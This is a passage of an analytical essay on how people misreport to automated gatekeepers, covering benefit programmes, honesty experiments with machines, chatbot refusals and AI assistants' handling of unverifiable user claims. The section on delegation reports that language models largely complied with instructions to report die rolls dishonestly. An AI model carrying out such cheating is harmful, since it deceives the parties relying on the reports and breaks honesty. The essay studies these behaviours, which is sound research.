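Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious similarities, 97 per cent of whom scored below 47. In a nationally representative survey, about half of people scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

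Camacho and Conover found more bunching below the cutoff where mayoral elections were close, which fits their explanation that local politicians lowered scores to win votes. Households could hardly have coordinated the bunching themselves. Some reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview, but the researchers did not measure how common this was. Björkegren and colleagues cite a later version of the study, which put the cost of the manipulation at 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

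The evidence from Colombia is therefore strong that people falsify data when the cutoff is known, but weak that clients are the ones who do it. In most cases, the recorded score matched the one the formula should have given for the recorded answers, so the program had calculated correctly and the false information was in the answers.

### What households hide in Mexico and Indonesia

Better evidence about clients themselves comes from Mexico's anti-poverty programme Oportunidades. Applicants reported their possessions and living conditions, and staff then visited their homes. *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compares what applicants said with what the visitors found. Many applicants hid possessions that might have disqualified them. According to a Wilson Center summary of the researchers' presentation, about 80 per cent of vehicle owners did not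 declare their vehicle. The economist Blattman, in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I’d thought of*, relays figures for individual items, including that 83 per cent of car owners and 53 per cent of washing machine owners did not declare them. These are shares of owners, so they do not mean that most applicants lied.

Larger benefits led to more hiding, as the formula predicts when B rises. But many applicants claimed things they did not have. According to Blattman's figures, 39 per cent of those without a toilet said they had one, and 32 per cent of those without tap water said they had it. These answers made them look less poor and could have disqualified them. Martinelli and Parker attribute this overreporting to embarrassment, and found that it fell as benefits rose. The simple model leaves out embarrassment because it assumes that telling the truth causes no discomfort. A threshold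 set high to catch exaggerated poverty would further harm people too ashamed to report how poor they are.

*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such questions change what people in Indonesia buy as well as what they say. In 2015 the government interviewed 25 million households to decide who would qualify for anti-poverty programmes. The researchers arranged for the questionnaire to ask about flat-screen televisions in some randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. They also randomised by province whether it asked about mobile-phone SIM cards or toilets.

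About six months later, households in the television provinces were 15 per cent less likely to report owning a flat-screen television in a separate national survey. Sales figures from shops did not fall, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 per cent of the drop came from reporting rather than a change in ownership. The drop had disappeared a year later. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect on what people reported.

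The study's title emphasises that people did not change their purchases, which is good news for governments that worry about discouraging poor families from buying useful things. Its findings on misreporting mostly agree with the Mexican ones, though the effect was short-lived and limited to one of four items. The households that hid their televisions gained nothing, because the national survey did not affect benefits and the secret formula did not use the television question. They seem to have acted on a guess about what the government wanted to know. Keeping a formula secret may therefore make misreporting less effective without preventing it.

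### An experiment with secrecy in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a decision formula secret with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders already used phone records to decide who could borrow. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings, roughly ten dollars, if the formula classified them as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly varied whether participants could see the formula.

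People who saw only the goal often guessed wrong. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, but participants trying to look like high earners did the opposite. Those who saw the formula moved closer to what it rewarded, although the changes were too variable to measure precisely. Across all the characteristics tested, disclosing a standard formula raised its average prediction error by 23 per cent, from $4.00 to $4.93.

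The researchers also built a formula that accounted for manipulation. In earlier weeks they had paid people to change particular habits and measured how much those habits changed. Texts were easy to manipulate, so the new formula for income gave the number of outgoing texts about a quarter of its previous weight. When people could see this formula, the error was $4.31, only 8 per cent more than with the standard formula kept secret. So an organisation might be able to publish its rule without losing much accuracy.

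The experiment supports Hu and colleagues' assumption that manipulation is easier for some people than for others. Participants at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, and people with better technical skills found it about 10 per cent easier. But the experiment is weaker evidence about lying, because participants actually made the calls and sent the texts, at the researchers' invitation, and deceived nobody. The formula also predicted income poorly to begin with, since phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income between participants.

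The Kenyan remedy would not help the carer's programme much. A lender with a thousand facts about someone's phone can rely more on the ones that are hard to fake, but the programme's form records only weekly hours, and typing 35 takes no more effort than typing 30.

### Doctors and insurers

None of these field studies separates people with good claims from people without them, and none varies the quality of a hearing. Doctors in the United States face a choice much like the carer's. Insurers there often refuse to pay for a treatment unless the patient's condition meets set criteria, and a doctor who thinks the refusal is wrong can appeal or describe the patient's condition falsely.

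A doctor might exaggerate the severity of a patient's condition, change the diagnosis on a bill or report symptoms the patient does not have. Doctors who believe that good care requires gaming the system, or whose patients ask them to deceive an insurer, may do so more readily.

The length of an appeal, its chance of success and the seriousness of the illness correspond closely to k, p and B in the carer's sums. The formula therefore predicts that doctors will be more willing to misrepresent the facts when an appeal is longer or less likely to succeed, and when the patient is sicker. Illness matters because a larger benefit adds more to the value of a false description than to that of an appeal, which can fail. In the carer's case, doubling the payment to 200 would make lying worth 150, the same as the good hearing.

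These are predictions from the model, not findings about what doctors do. Doctors would also be unusual clients, because they are likely to know the insurers' criteria, any lie they tell is for somebody else, and many will have made enough appeals to judge whether another is worth the trouble. The carer, filling in her form for the first time, would have to guess how long a hearing would take and whether anyone there would believe her.

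## Whether people lie more readily to machines

In the carer example, each false hour reduced the value of the payment to her by 10, whether she typed it into a form or told a clerk. The fourth step of the argument is that this reduction is smaller with a machine because people mind lying to it less. If so, automation would increase misrepresentation even if the rule, the payment and the risk of getting caught stayed the same.

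Researchers can rarely tell whether a particular person is lying, so many experiments use games of chance to estimate how much a whole group lies. Participants toss a coin in private and are paid if they report the winning side. A fair coin lands on that side about half the time, so reported wins above that share suggest lying.

### Coin tosses in Zurich

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) used such a game to compare lying to people with lying to machines in two experiments with 848 participants. In the first, 468 students in Zurich each tossed a coin ten times, usually at home. They earned 2 Swiss francs, about $2, for every toss they reported as a win.

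The groups differed only in how they reported. One group told an experimenter the results over Skype, with the video off. Another typed them to an experimenter in a Skype chat. A third group entered them in an online form, and a fourth called an automated line where a recording of an experimenter's voice prompted them for each result. All participants knew that the experimenters had their names and would not ask about the results.

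If a group reports a share p of its tosses as wins, its estimated cheating rate is 2p − 1. This is the share of losing tosses that people reported as wins, not the share of people who lied. In the first round, the form group reported 62 per cent of its tosses as wins, so its cheating rate was (2 × 0.62) − 1, or 24 per cent. The table combines both rounds.

| How people reported | Participants | Estimated cheating rate |
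|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 152 | 7.6% |
| Typed chat with a person | 86 | 11.8% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 23.4% |

A participant loses five of ten tosses on average. People using the form therefore reported an average of slightly more than one loss as a win, which earned them a little over 2 francs.

Participants who heard a recorded human voice, with nobody listening, cheated about as much as those who used the form. Typing to a person instead of speaking made no significant difference. The presence of a person therefore seems to have mattered much more than hearing a human voice.

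Maréchal and colleagues think people were more honest with a person because they wanted to look honest. An honest participant has a 5.5 per cent chance of eight or more wins, but 8.4 per cent claimed that many when reporting to a person and 20.9 per cent did when reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are more believable, were about equally common in both cases. Fear of punishment explains the pattern less well, since cautious people did not respond significantly more strongly to a person's presence.

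In the second experiment, 380 new participants reported ten tosses on a form and then chose how to report ten more. About half chose the form again, and the rest chose a call with a person. Participants were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round, so suspected cheaters tended to avoid talking to a person.

Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could offer both channels and investigate customers who avoid human staff. That would be a crude test, because someone who claimed eight wins was only about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the form than someone who claimed five, and many honest people also preferred it. Some clients have good reasons to avoid a call, such as deafness or anxiety.

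Other research is less consistent. Maréchal and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one by Abeler, Becker and Falk and one by Conrads and Lotz, that found no significant difference in honesty between people using a telephone and people using a computer.

### Chatbots and plain forms

The first Zurich experiment ran in late 2013, with a second round a year later. At the time, an automated telephone line could do little more than play recordings. Biener and Waeber (2024), in *Would I lie to you?*, ran a similar test with a chatbot. Participants reported the result of a private random draw, which determined their pay, to either the chatbot or a person. The researchers also varied how far the other party seemed able to act for itself.

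Signs of agency made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot. When both showed them, people were more honest with the human. In an earlier working paper by Biener and Waeber, people were least honest with a chatbot that could not show agency. These results support the Zurich finding and suggest that making a chatbot seem more independent will not necessarily make people treat it like a person.

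But Biener and Waeber also found that people were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a human. In the Zurich experiment, however, people cheated about twice as much on the form as in the chat. Perhaps people regard a form as an official document and a chatbot as an imitation of a person, but neither experiment establishes this.

The disagreement matters because many agencies stopped taking applications in person long ago and are now adding chatbots to their forms. The Zurich results suggest that most of any loss of honesty happened when forms replaced clerks, while Biener and Waeber's results suggest that it could happen now, as chatbots replace forms.

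Current language models can also ask follow-up questions. If the carer typed 35, a chatbot could ask her to describe last Tuesday, and she might find it harder to invent a whole day than a number. The Zurich experiments deliberately excluded this by promising participants that nobody would question their results.

### What people expect to do

In much of the research on AI and honesty, participants imagine a situation. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) used four samples of British adults recruited online.

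In the pilot study, participants read about a traveller called Sam, who had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 without proof. They guessed how much he would claim when either an employee or an AI handled the request. In the other three studies, participants imagined that an employee or a chatbot had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop, and rated how likely they were to keep the money. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in answers depended on whether the agent was human or AI. The Study 1 figure is calculated from the published test result.

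| Study | Participants | Average with a human | Average with AI | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: Sam's claim | 94 | £726 | £807 | 4.4% |
| Study 1: keeping £200 | 128 | 4.74 | 5.41 | 3.1% |
| Study 2: chance of detection varied | 241 | 5.87 | 6.56 | 1.9% |
| Study 3: reminder of being judged | 196 | 4.46 | 4.94 | 1.7% |

All four differences are in the same direction, but they are small, and the last is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Study 2 also seems to contain a reporting error. The paper gives the AI group an average of 6.56 and a standard deviation of 2.53, a combination that is impossible on the seven-point scale it describes.

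Espartel and colleagues attribute the differences to perceived social judgment, or how much people feel that the other party can form a moral opinion of them. Participants felt less judged by the AI, and those who felt less judged were more willing to keep the money. In Study 2, this pattern was strongest among people who cared less about being moral and thought the company would not notice.

In Study 3, some participants first wrote about a time they had worried about somebody's opinion of them. This did not make them feel more judged by the chatbot. An agency's reminder about honesty might therefore do little to replace the effect of dealing with a person, although the study did not test the warnings that official forms usually carry.

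Study 3 also asked participants to choose between keeping the £200 and reporting the mistake, and their choices did not differ significantly between human and AI agents. This choice was hypothetical, with no real money involved. Three of the four studies were about staying silent over a company's mistake, and the pilot asked about somebody else's lie, so none measured whether participants would themselves lie to a machine.

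Studies suggest that the design of the machine matters. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) found across four studies that people were more inclined to behave unethically towards AI and robots because they expected to feel less guilty. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the effect, although the recorded human voice in Zurich had done little to keep people honest. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, based on one field study and four imagined scenarios, reports more misconduct towards AI in a servant role than towards AI in a partner role.

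### Embarrassing truths

If wanting to look good makes people more honest with a person, it should also make them hide embarrassing truths from that person, so they could be more truthful with a machine. Weisband and Kiesler (1996) combined 39 studies in "Self Disclosure on Computer Forms" and found that people revealed more about themselves when a computer asked the questions. The effect was larger when the computer was compared with a face-to-face interview, when the questions were sensitive, and among medical and psychiatric patients.

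In "It's Only a Computer", Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had an animated interviewer ask people about themselves in a health screening. Some participants believed that software controlled the interviewer, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was software said they were less afraid to disclose things, made less effort to manage the impression they gave, and showed sadness more openly. Everyone saw the same animated figure, so the difference came from what they believed about who was listening.

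Studies of customers have found similar results. Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi, in *Robots with hearts*, summarise experiments in which people preferred to give sensitive information to AI because they thought it could not judge them. Dolan (2024), in *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans?*, reports that embarrassment can lead shoppers to prefer a chatbot, although many people generally prefer human staff.

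These findings are compatible with the coin-toss results. Wanting to look good is part of why a student who lost a toss tells the truth despite a financial reason to lie. The same motive can lead a patient to lie about an embarrassing illness, even though there is a medical reason to tell the truth. If people care less about looking good to a machine, the student will lie more and the patient less.

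On the VI-SPDAT, the American questionnaire about homelessness, admitting to drug dealing or sex work can raise a person's score. If a computer asked about these activities instead of a shelter worker, both truthful admissions and false claims might become more common.

Answering to a computer would not make people more honest when they fear something worse than embarrassment. The young woman who lied in her mental health assessment to avoid a hospital admission would have the same reason to lie to software that could send her there.

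### Self-presentation to an AI

People also describe themselves differently to a machine, without necessarily lying. "AI assessment changes human behavior" (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who thought an AI was assessing them stressed their analytical traits and played down their intuition and emotions more than people who expected a human assessor, because they believed that AI values analytical ability more highly.

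This is misrepresentation only if people claim traits they think they lack, or choose true ones to leave a false impression. A job applicant who is both logical and kind can honestly emphasise either quality. But honest answers can still give an employer worse information. If every applicant describes themselves as analytical, the employer learns little about who would be patient with an upset customer.

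The same habit could hurt the carer if an agency replaced its numeric box with a chatbot. She might assume that the software needed figures, report her 30 hours and leave out how suddenly the bad weeks come. A good system could use that fact, but only if she mentioned it. The Kenyan experiment with a secret formula showed that clients' guesses about what software takes into account are unreliable.

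People may also put in a different kind of effort when a machine judges their work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures. They told the workers whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions, and offered a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent.

Workers with the AI grader wrote longer captions in less time, but the quality was lower relative to length. Their rate of using outside tools was also 9.7 percentage points higher, almost double the rate among workers with a human grader. The researchers detected outside tool use mainly by checking whether workers had pasted in text.

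This experiment measured paid work, so it is better evidence of how people behave than a scenario about an imagined discount. But Almog and colleagues chose not to block pasting, and using a tool is not the same as lying about the picture. Clients who expect software to read their applications may use software to write them, whether or not the contents are true.

### When an assistant fills in the form

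A client who uses an AI assistant may never have to type a false answer. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) examined what happens when people let a machine report for them. In one task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more if the reported number was higher.

When participants reported die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to tell a program how to report the rolls, in one of three ways. One group wrote an exact rule for each number on the die, and about 75 per cent were honest. A second group chose the example data from which the program would learn, and around 50 per cent were honest, according to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*. A third group set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, and only 12 to 16 per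 cent were honest.

Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly, for example by telling the program to report a 2 as a 6. Those who set a goal could ask for profit without telling the program to lie. One participant quoted by Scientific American told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that a bit more money would not make them "too sad". Results were similar when participants could choose whether to delegate.

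The 95 per cent figure also counts against the simplest version of the argument. Those people were entering numbers into a computer and could have earned more by lying, but almost all told the truth. They may have been more honest because the researchers knew what each person had rolled, whereas the coin tosses in Zurich were private.

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. People did not consistently ask the machine to cheat more often than the human. The larger difference was that most human agents refused fully dishonest requests, even though obeying would have earned them money, while the models overwhelmingly complied, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?*. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer assistants might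 refuse more often. Extra instructions against cheating reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Whether the carer has to lie knowingly to get the payment depends largely on how the assistant works. If it asks for her weekly hours and copies the answer into the box, she still has to choose between 30 and 35. If she can type "get me this payment", it might enter 35 without asking her. She would still be misrepresenting her case if she realised the number was false and submitted it anyway, but if she never looked, she might believe she had told the truth.

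An assistant could also make her answer more accurate by asking whether she gets up at night and checking whether the programme counts those hours. Clients with a good adviser already get this sort of help, and an assistant could give it to people who have nobody to ask.

Assistants could also produce the same false answer for many people. If thousands of carers gave a popular assistant the same goal, their figures might bunch at exactly 35 hours, as Colombia's poverty scores bunched just below the cutoff. An agency could notice the bunching but would not know which carers had really provided 35 hours of care, or which of the others knew what the assistant was doing.

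### From coin tosses to benefit claims

The coin-toss experiments are good evidence that some people lie more to a machine for a small, unearned gain. But the argument about automated gatekeepers mostly concerns people with good claims, who may badly need what they are applying for. Dealing with a machine could affect their honesty less, more or in a different way.

High stakes could make it matter less whether people report to a machine or a person. Suppose that each false hour the carer claims takes 10 off the value of the payment to her if she types it into a form, and 16 if she says it to a clerk. If overstating by five hours gets her a payment worth 100, she gains 50 on the form and 20 with the clerk, so she would lie to either. If the payment were worth only 60, she would gain 10 on the form but lose 20 with the clerk, so she would lie only on the form. The Zurich students could win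 at most 20 francs. The American mothers needed the money to get by, and they hid their earnings from welfare caseworkers even face to face.

A sense of entitlement could either reduce or increase the difference between how readily people lie to a clerk and to a machine. A student who reports a losing toss as a win knows that the money is undeserved, but the carer can tell herself that the programme was meant for her. She may therefore feel little shame in front of a clerk, which would again reduce the difference. But she might also find it easier to be honest with a clerk, because she could explain the bad weeks.

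The Zurich experiments left out this second effect. The experimenter on the call could do nothing for a participant who had lost a toss, and the participant had nothing to explain. The nearest equivalent in a benefits office would be a call-centre worker who asks for weekly hours and types the answer into the same form. This worker might get more truthful answers than the form alone, but the carer might then say 30 and the software would refuse her. When a category fits people badly, making them more honest can increase wrongful refusals unless somebody can act on the rest of what they say.

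Real clients also face checks and penalties that the students did not. A benefit claimant may be more afraid to lie to software than to a clerk, thinking that software can more easily compare an answer with tax and bank records. In Espartel and colleagues' Study 2, a higher chance of detection weakened the link between feeling unjudged and being willing to keep the money. Clients might also fear the software more than its powers justify, and the experiments with private coin tosses cannot measure that fear.

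A direct test would randomly assign real applicants to a clerk or to software that asked the same questions, then check a sample of answers from both groups, perhaps through home visits like those in Mexico. None of the experiments described here compared real benefit applicants in this way. Hours of care would be harder to check than possessions, because someone who visited in an ordinary week would not see what happens in a bad week.

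## Refusals and what people do after them

Participants in the coin-toss experiments reported each result once, and nobody turned them down. Real clients are often refused and then decide whether to try again. The fifth step of the argument is that when clients cannot answer a refusal, they learn from it which description works. A refusal is any response that ends or blocks a request, including a dead end in a form. What a client can learn from one depends on what the gate refused.

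### Four kinds of refusal

A refusal on the merits means that the gate checked the case against its conditions and the case did not meet them. The carer's refusal at 30 hours is of this kind, so she knows exactly which answer to change.

A refusal over a missing document doesn't settle whether the person qualifies. The veteran in Timothy Scott's example, whose phone ran out of data during an upload, may well have qualified. The honest remedy is to send the document again, but the veteran has to know that it never arrived. Someone told only that their benefit is ending could assume their income was too high and change a correct figure.

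When a chatbot replies "I'm unable to answer that question", the client cannot tell whether it misunderstood, lacks the information or has instructions to avoid the subject. Rephrasing the question helps mainly if the chatbot misunderstood it.

A refusal to pass a client to staff reveals nothing about the case, but the client can learn from it how the menu works. A client who chooses "complaints" and gets a recording, then chooses "new policies" and gets a person, will probably start with "new policies" next time.

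### How retries reveal a rule

People can work out a gate's rule if they get unlimited free retries, even if they are never given a reason for refusal. Suppose the carer does not know the threshold and finds a web page that lets people check whether they would qualify. A week has 168 hours, so she could enter 84, then 42 or 126 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Eight tries would find any whole-number threshold. On the real form, an acceptance would end the search, so she would more likely work upwards from 30 and be accepted on her fifth retry.

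A client learns less from each refusal when the form is longer. If a form has ten yes-or-no questions and just one answer caused the refusal, she can find it in at most ten retries by changing one answer at a time. If two answers were each enough to refuse her, no single change would work, and she might have to try all 45 pairs. Clients can also share what they learn, as homeless people in Seattle did, so that others need fewer retries.

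An organisation can make retries harder by imposing a waiting period, or by keeping the earlier answers and questioning any change. But honest people also change their answers to correct mistakes. A carer who mistyped 38 hours as 30 and corrects it leaves the same record as one who gives 30 hours of care and decides to claim 38.

### The dilemma of reasons

When an organisation fully explains a refusal, it helps honest people correct mistakes, but it also helps dishonest people adjust their stories. If it explains nothing, both have to guess why they were refused.

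Suppose a programme refuses 100 people. Sixty of them qualify but filled in the form wrongly, and the programme is not meant for the other 40. If they are told the exact reason, 90 per cent of the first group correct their mistake and half of the second group enter a false answer that works. If they are given no reason, 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second find the answer that gets them in.

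| What the programme tells them | Admitted after correcting a mistake | Admitted after a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reason | 54 | 20 |
| Nothing | 18 | 8 |

Giving the reason admits 36 more people who should get in and 12 more who should not. This is worthwhile unless a wrongful admission does more than three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. But if only 10 of the 100 had made a mistake, giving the reason would admit 6 more of them and 27 more of the others. An organisation therefore needs to know why people fail before it decides how much to tell them, and it could find out by having staff investigate a random sample of refusals.

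The carer belongs to neither group, because she made no mistake and the programme is meant for her. From the exact reason for her refusal she learns which number to falsify, but she still has no truthful way to qualify. If she could get a hearing, she could use the same reason to work out which fact to bring to it.

The dilemma is less severe when the reason concerns something hard to fake. "Your March payslip is missing" helps a person who has the payslip much more than one who would have to forge it, whereas "Your weekly hours are below 35" helps everybody equally, since anyone can type a larger number. An organisation can therefore usually explain a missing document in full, even if it hesitates over facts that clients report themselves. It can also ask a question before refusing, such as "Do your hours change from week to week?", which would let the carer explain their hours and reveal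 less than stating the threshold would. The organisation has less choice where the law requires an explanation.

### Bank chatbots in 2023

Customer service has produced many complaints about refusals of the last two kinds, in which a chatbot gives no useful answer and no route to staff. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, reported in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that the ten largest commercial banks all used chatbots, and that about 98 million people, or 37 per cent of the population, had dealt with one in 2022. Most of the industry still relied at least partly on simple programs that followed a decision tree or matched keywords. Banks liked chatbots because they were always available and saved an estimated 70 cents per interaction.

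The CFPB used the term "doom loops" for conversations that keep returning the customer to the same unhelpful replies. One person had received a demand for a debt they said they did not owe. The telephone system asked for account details and the chatbot told them to log in, but they had no account. The designers had apparently assumed that everyone who got in touch would be a customer, so this person had no truthful answer to give. Another customer was caught in a loop with a virtual assistant on the day a credit card payment was due, and expected a late fee as a result.

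Some systems recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words. The CFPB compared this to typing commands into a computer, which works only if the user knows the correct phrase. It said the same of staff who must follow a script, so the problem is not limited to software. People with limited English had the most trouble.

These complaints support part of the fifth step. Customers had to discover which description worked, and failed attempts were one of the few ways to do so. But a customer who learns to say "I dispute this charge" instead of "this is wrong" has not lied, and has only learned the wording the chatbot recognizes. The complaints also do not measure how often chatbots failed, because customers who got what they wanted had no reason to write to a regulator.

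### A sidewalk in Atlanta

Better evidence of a false description comes from Atlanta's 311 service, which takes reports of problems such as potholes and uncollected rubbish. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed 144 city survey comments from users of the service's chatbot, left between January 2023 and April 2024. One commenter had a problem with a sidewalk but "had to say it was the street in order to have a case".

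This is very close to what the fifth step predicts. The gate did not open a case for the true description, and the resident found a false one that it accepted. This may not quite have been a lie, because the resident could have thought the city's "street" category included sidewalks. Nobody gained anything they weren't entitled to, although the wrong team might have gone to inspect the road.

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to keyword matching. The chatbot recognised only terms in its database, then asked users to confirm its interpretation by choosing from a long list, often over several rounds. After a mistake, users had to start again. Another commenter asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Telephone staff coped with vague descriptions much more easily. Residents could still ring them, and the chatbot's share of all requests rose only from 1.79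 to 2.58 per cent, so few people depended on finding the right keyword.

A language model could probably work out that a cracked sidewalk needs repair whatever the category is called, but it may still fail to connect anyone to staff. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) describes the case of Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. An assistant that introduced itself as generative AI could not process her request and asked whether she wanted to talk to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times. "Yes" is easy to interpret, so the fault probably lay in the link to staff and not in the program's grasp of language. Pollick had also described her problem truthfully and clearly, and there was no better description for her to learn.

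### Friction that saves money

Some dead ends are design faults, but a company can also profit from them. In "Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers" (2019), the marketing scholars Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu used a mathematical model to show why a company might send complaints first to staff who have little power to pay compensation. Some customers give up at that stage, so the company pays fewer claims. A chatbot can handle that first stage more cheaply. The CFPB suggested that replacing staff with software may be an intentional way to raise revenue, since software may be less likely to waive a fee or negotiate.

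Suppose a company owes 1,000 customers $40 each and makes the refund so tedious to claim that 600 give up, which saves it $24,000. If 300 of those 600 then leave, and each would have brought in $100 of profit, the company loses $30,000 and would have done better to pay the refunds. If customers can't leave, the company keeps the $24,000.

Some friction is legitimate because a little effort deters people from making claims they do not care about. But it also favors people with patience and free time, which have little to do with whether their claims are good. A determined cheat may outlast an honest customer who has less time. Outsiders also cannot easily distinguish a company that wants people to give up from one that has neglected its chatbot, and neither the model nor the CFPB's suggestion establishes how many companies create friction on purpose.

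AI developers have relied on customers' freedom to leave. The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives businesses that build on those models broad latitude, partly because those that restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market" (OpenAI, 2025). That expectation is reasonable for a shop but less so for a bank that already holds the customer's money, since, as the CFPB noted, people seldom discover how bad a chatbot is until something goes wrong. It does not apply to benefits claimants, who have no competing agency to go to.

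### What customers do next

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation and complaining to it. Someone refused by a chatbot can also try again, or pick a menu option that does not match their purpose. Each of these appears in the evidence. One bank customer asked in three separate chats for the same dispute to be opened. The Atlanta resident changed the description. Others complained to a regulator, and Pollick's case appeared in a consumer advocate's column.

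The proportions of refused people who give up or lie to get through are unknown. Most people who give up don't complain, and a lie that works is easy to miss. For example, a caller who pretends to be a buyer and reaches a person through the sales menu has no reason to mention it in a survey about the chatbot.

There is little evidence that refusal itself causes lying. Nobody was refused in the coin-toss experiments. In Colombia, false scores multiplied after officials learned the formula, and in Indonesia, households concealed televisions even though they had no earlier refusals to learn from. People can clearly misreport because of what they know or guess about a rule, before they have ever been refused under it. The resident in Atlanta may have tried "sidewalk" first, or may have seen no such option.

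Even if people did lie more after a refusal, the cause might be anger rather than learning. In "Fairness and Cheating" (2012), the economists Daniel Houser, Stefan Vetter and Joachim Winter found that people who felt unfairly treated when another player divided money were more likely to cheat on a coin toss afterwards. Nothing in the first game taught them how to cheat in the second, so resentment is the likelier cause.

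Clients may lie after a refusal because they have learned from it or because they are angry, and the two explanations predict different lies. A client who has learned from a refusal will change the answer that caused it, and will do so more often if the refusal came with a reason. An angry client might also exaggerate in other answers, or cheat the organisation over something unrelated. An experiment could refuse some applicants for a small grant at random, give half of them a reason and let some of them reply, then check every answer on their second application. The results would matter for policy, because withholding reasons could reduce the learning but increase the anger.

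### Refunds and invented photographs

Online shops often refund cheap goods on the strength of a photograph of the damage, since posting them back would cost more than they are worth. This used to separate honest customers from dishonest ones fairly well, because a customer with an intact cup would have had to break it to get the photograph. Image generators have made such photographs much easier to fake.

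WIRED described one case in *Scammers in China Are Using AI-Generated Images to Get Refunds* (2025). A buyer sent the crab seller Gao Jing pictures and videos of crabs that had supposedly arrived dead. Gao, who comes from a family of crab farmers, noticed that the numbers of males and females differed between the videos. The police concluded that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days.

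The case shows how the fraud works but gives little support for the fifth step. Nothing suggests that the buyer first made an honest claim and was refused. It looks like ordinary fraud that a new tool has made easier. The case also doesn't show how common such claims are. Estimates often come from companies that sell fraud detection, and a percentage increase means little without the starting number. Merchants' own counts would be more useful, though most merchants know their goods less well than Gao knows crabs, and they can count only the fakes they catch.

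A closer match for the carer would be a customer whose crabs did arrive dead but who threw them away before the shop asked for a picture. The shop refuses the claim because the customer can no longer provide one. If the customer then generated a picture of dead crabs, they would be fabricating evidence for a true claim. Shops probably receive some pictures like this, and nobody could distinguish them from pictures sent with false claims by studying the image.

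### Assistants that cannot check who is asking

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also act as gatekeepers when they decide whether to give information or carry out a task. They may treat a question about dangerous doses of a medicine differently if the user says they are a nurse. Anyone can easily make that claim, and the assistant usually has no way to check it.

An assistant can complete a request without relying on what the user claims. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) define an assistant's trust as its willingness to act on a claim that could be mistaken or deceptive. If a user says they have backed up their files and asks how to reset a computer, a trusting assistant gives the steps. A less trusting one first explains how to check the backup, then gives the same steps, which delays an honest user by a few seconds. A benefits gate could sometimes help without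 relying on claims too, for instance by giving everyone the same general information without asking who they are.

That does not help when the answer itself is the risk. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, says that because Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to, it should imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, but other requests are harmless enough to grant even if most senders have bad intentions.

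Suppose 1,000 people say they are nurses and ask the same question. Each honest person gains 1 unit of benefit from the answer, and each dishonest person uses it to do h units of harm. If 990 are honest and 10 are dishonest, answering is better than refusing as long as h is below 99. If people learn that the claim works and another 190 dishonest people start making it, that limit falls to just under 5.

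The constitution lets Claude take such claims into account. Claude may give more latitude on maximum doses where there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors. It should also look harder at a request to relax its usual caution than at a request to be more careful. This makes sense because few people would gain by lying to get a more cautious answer. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, but it does not always have to explain why. A user who gets such a refusal at least knows that rewording the request would not be an honest way around it.

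OpenAI approaches the problem mainly through levels of authority. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI ranked its own fixed rules first, then its other rules, then instructions from the business running the application, and then instructions from the user. Below these came weaker defaults, which contextual cues could override. A user's statement about themselves could therefore change a default but could not override a higher rule. OpenAI could also set rules that varied with a user's age, and users' instructions could not cancel them.

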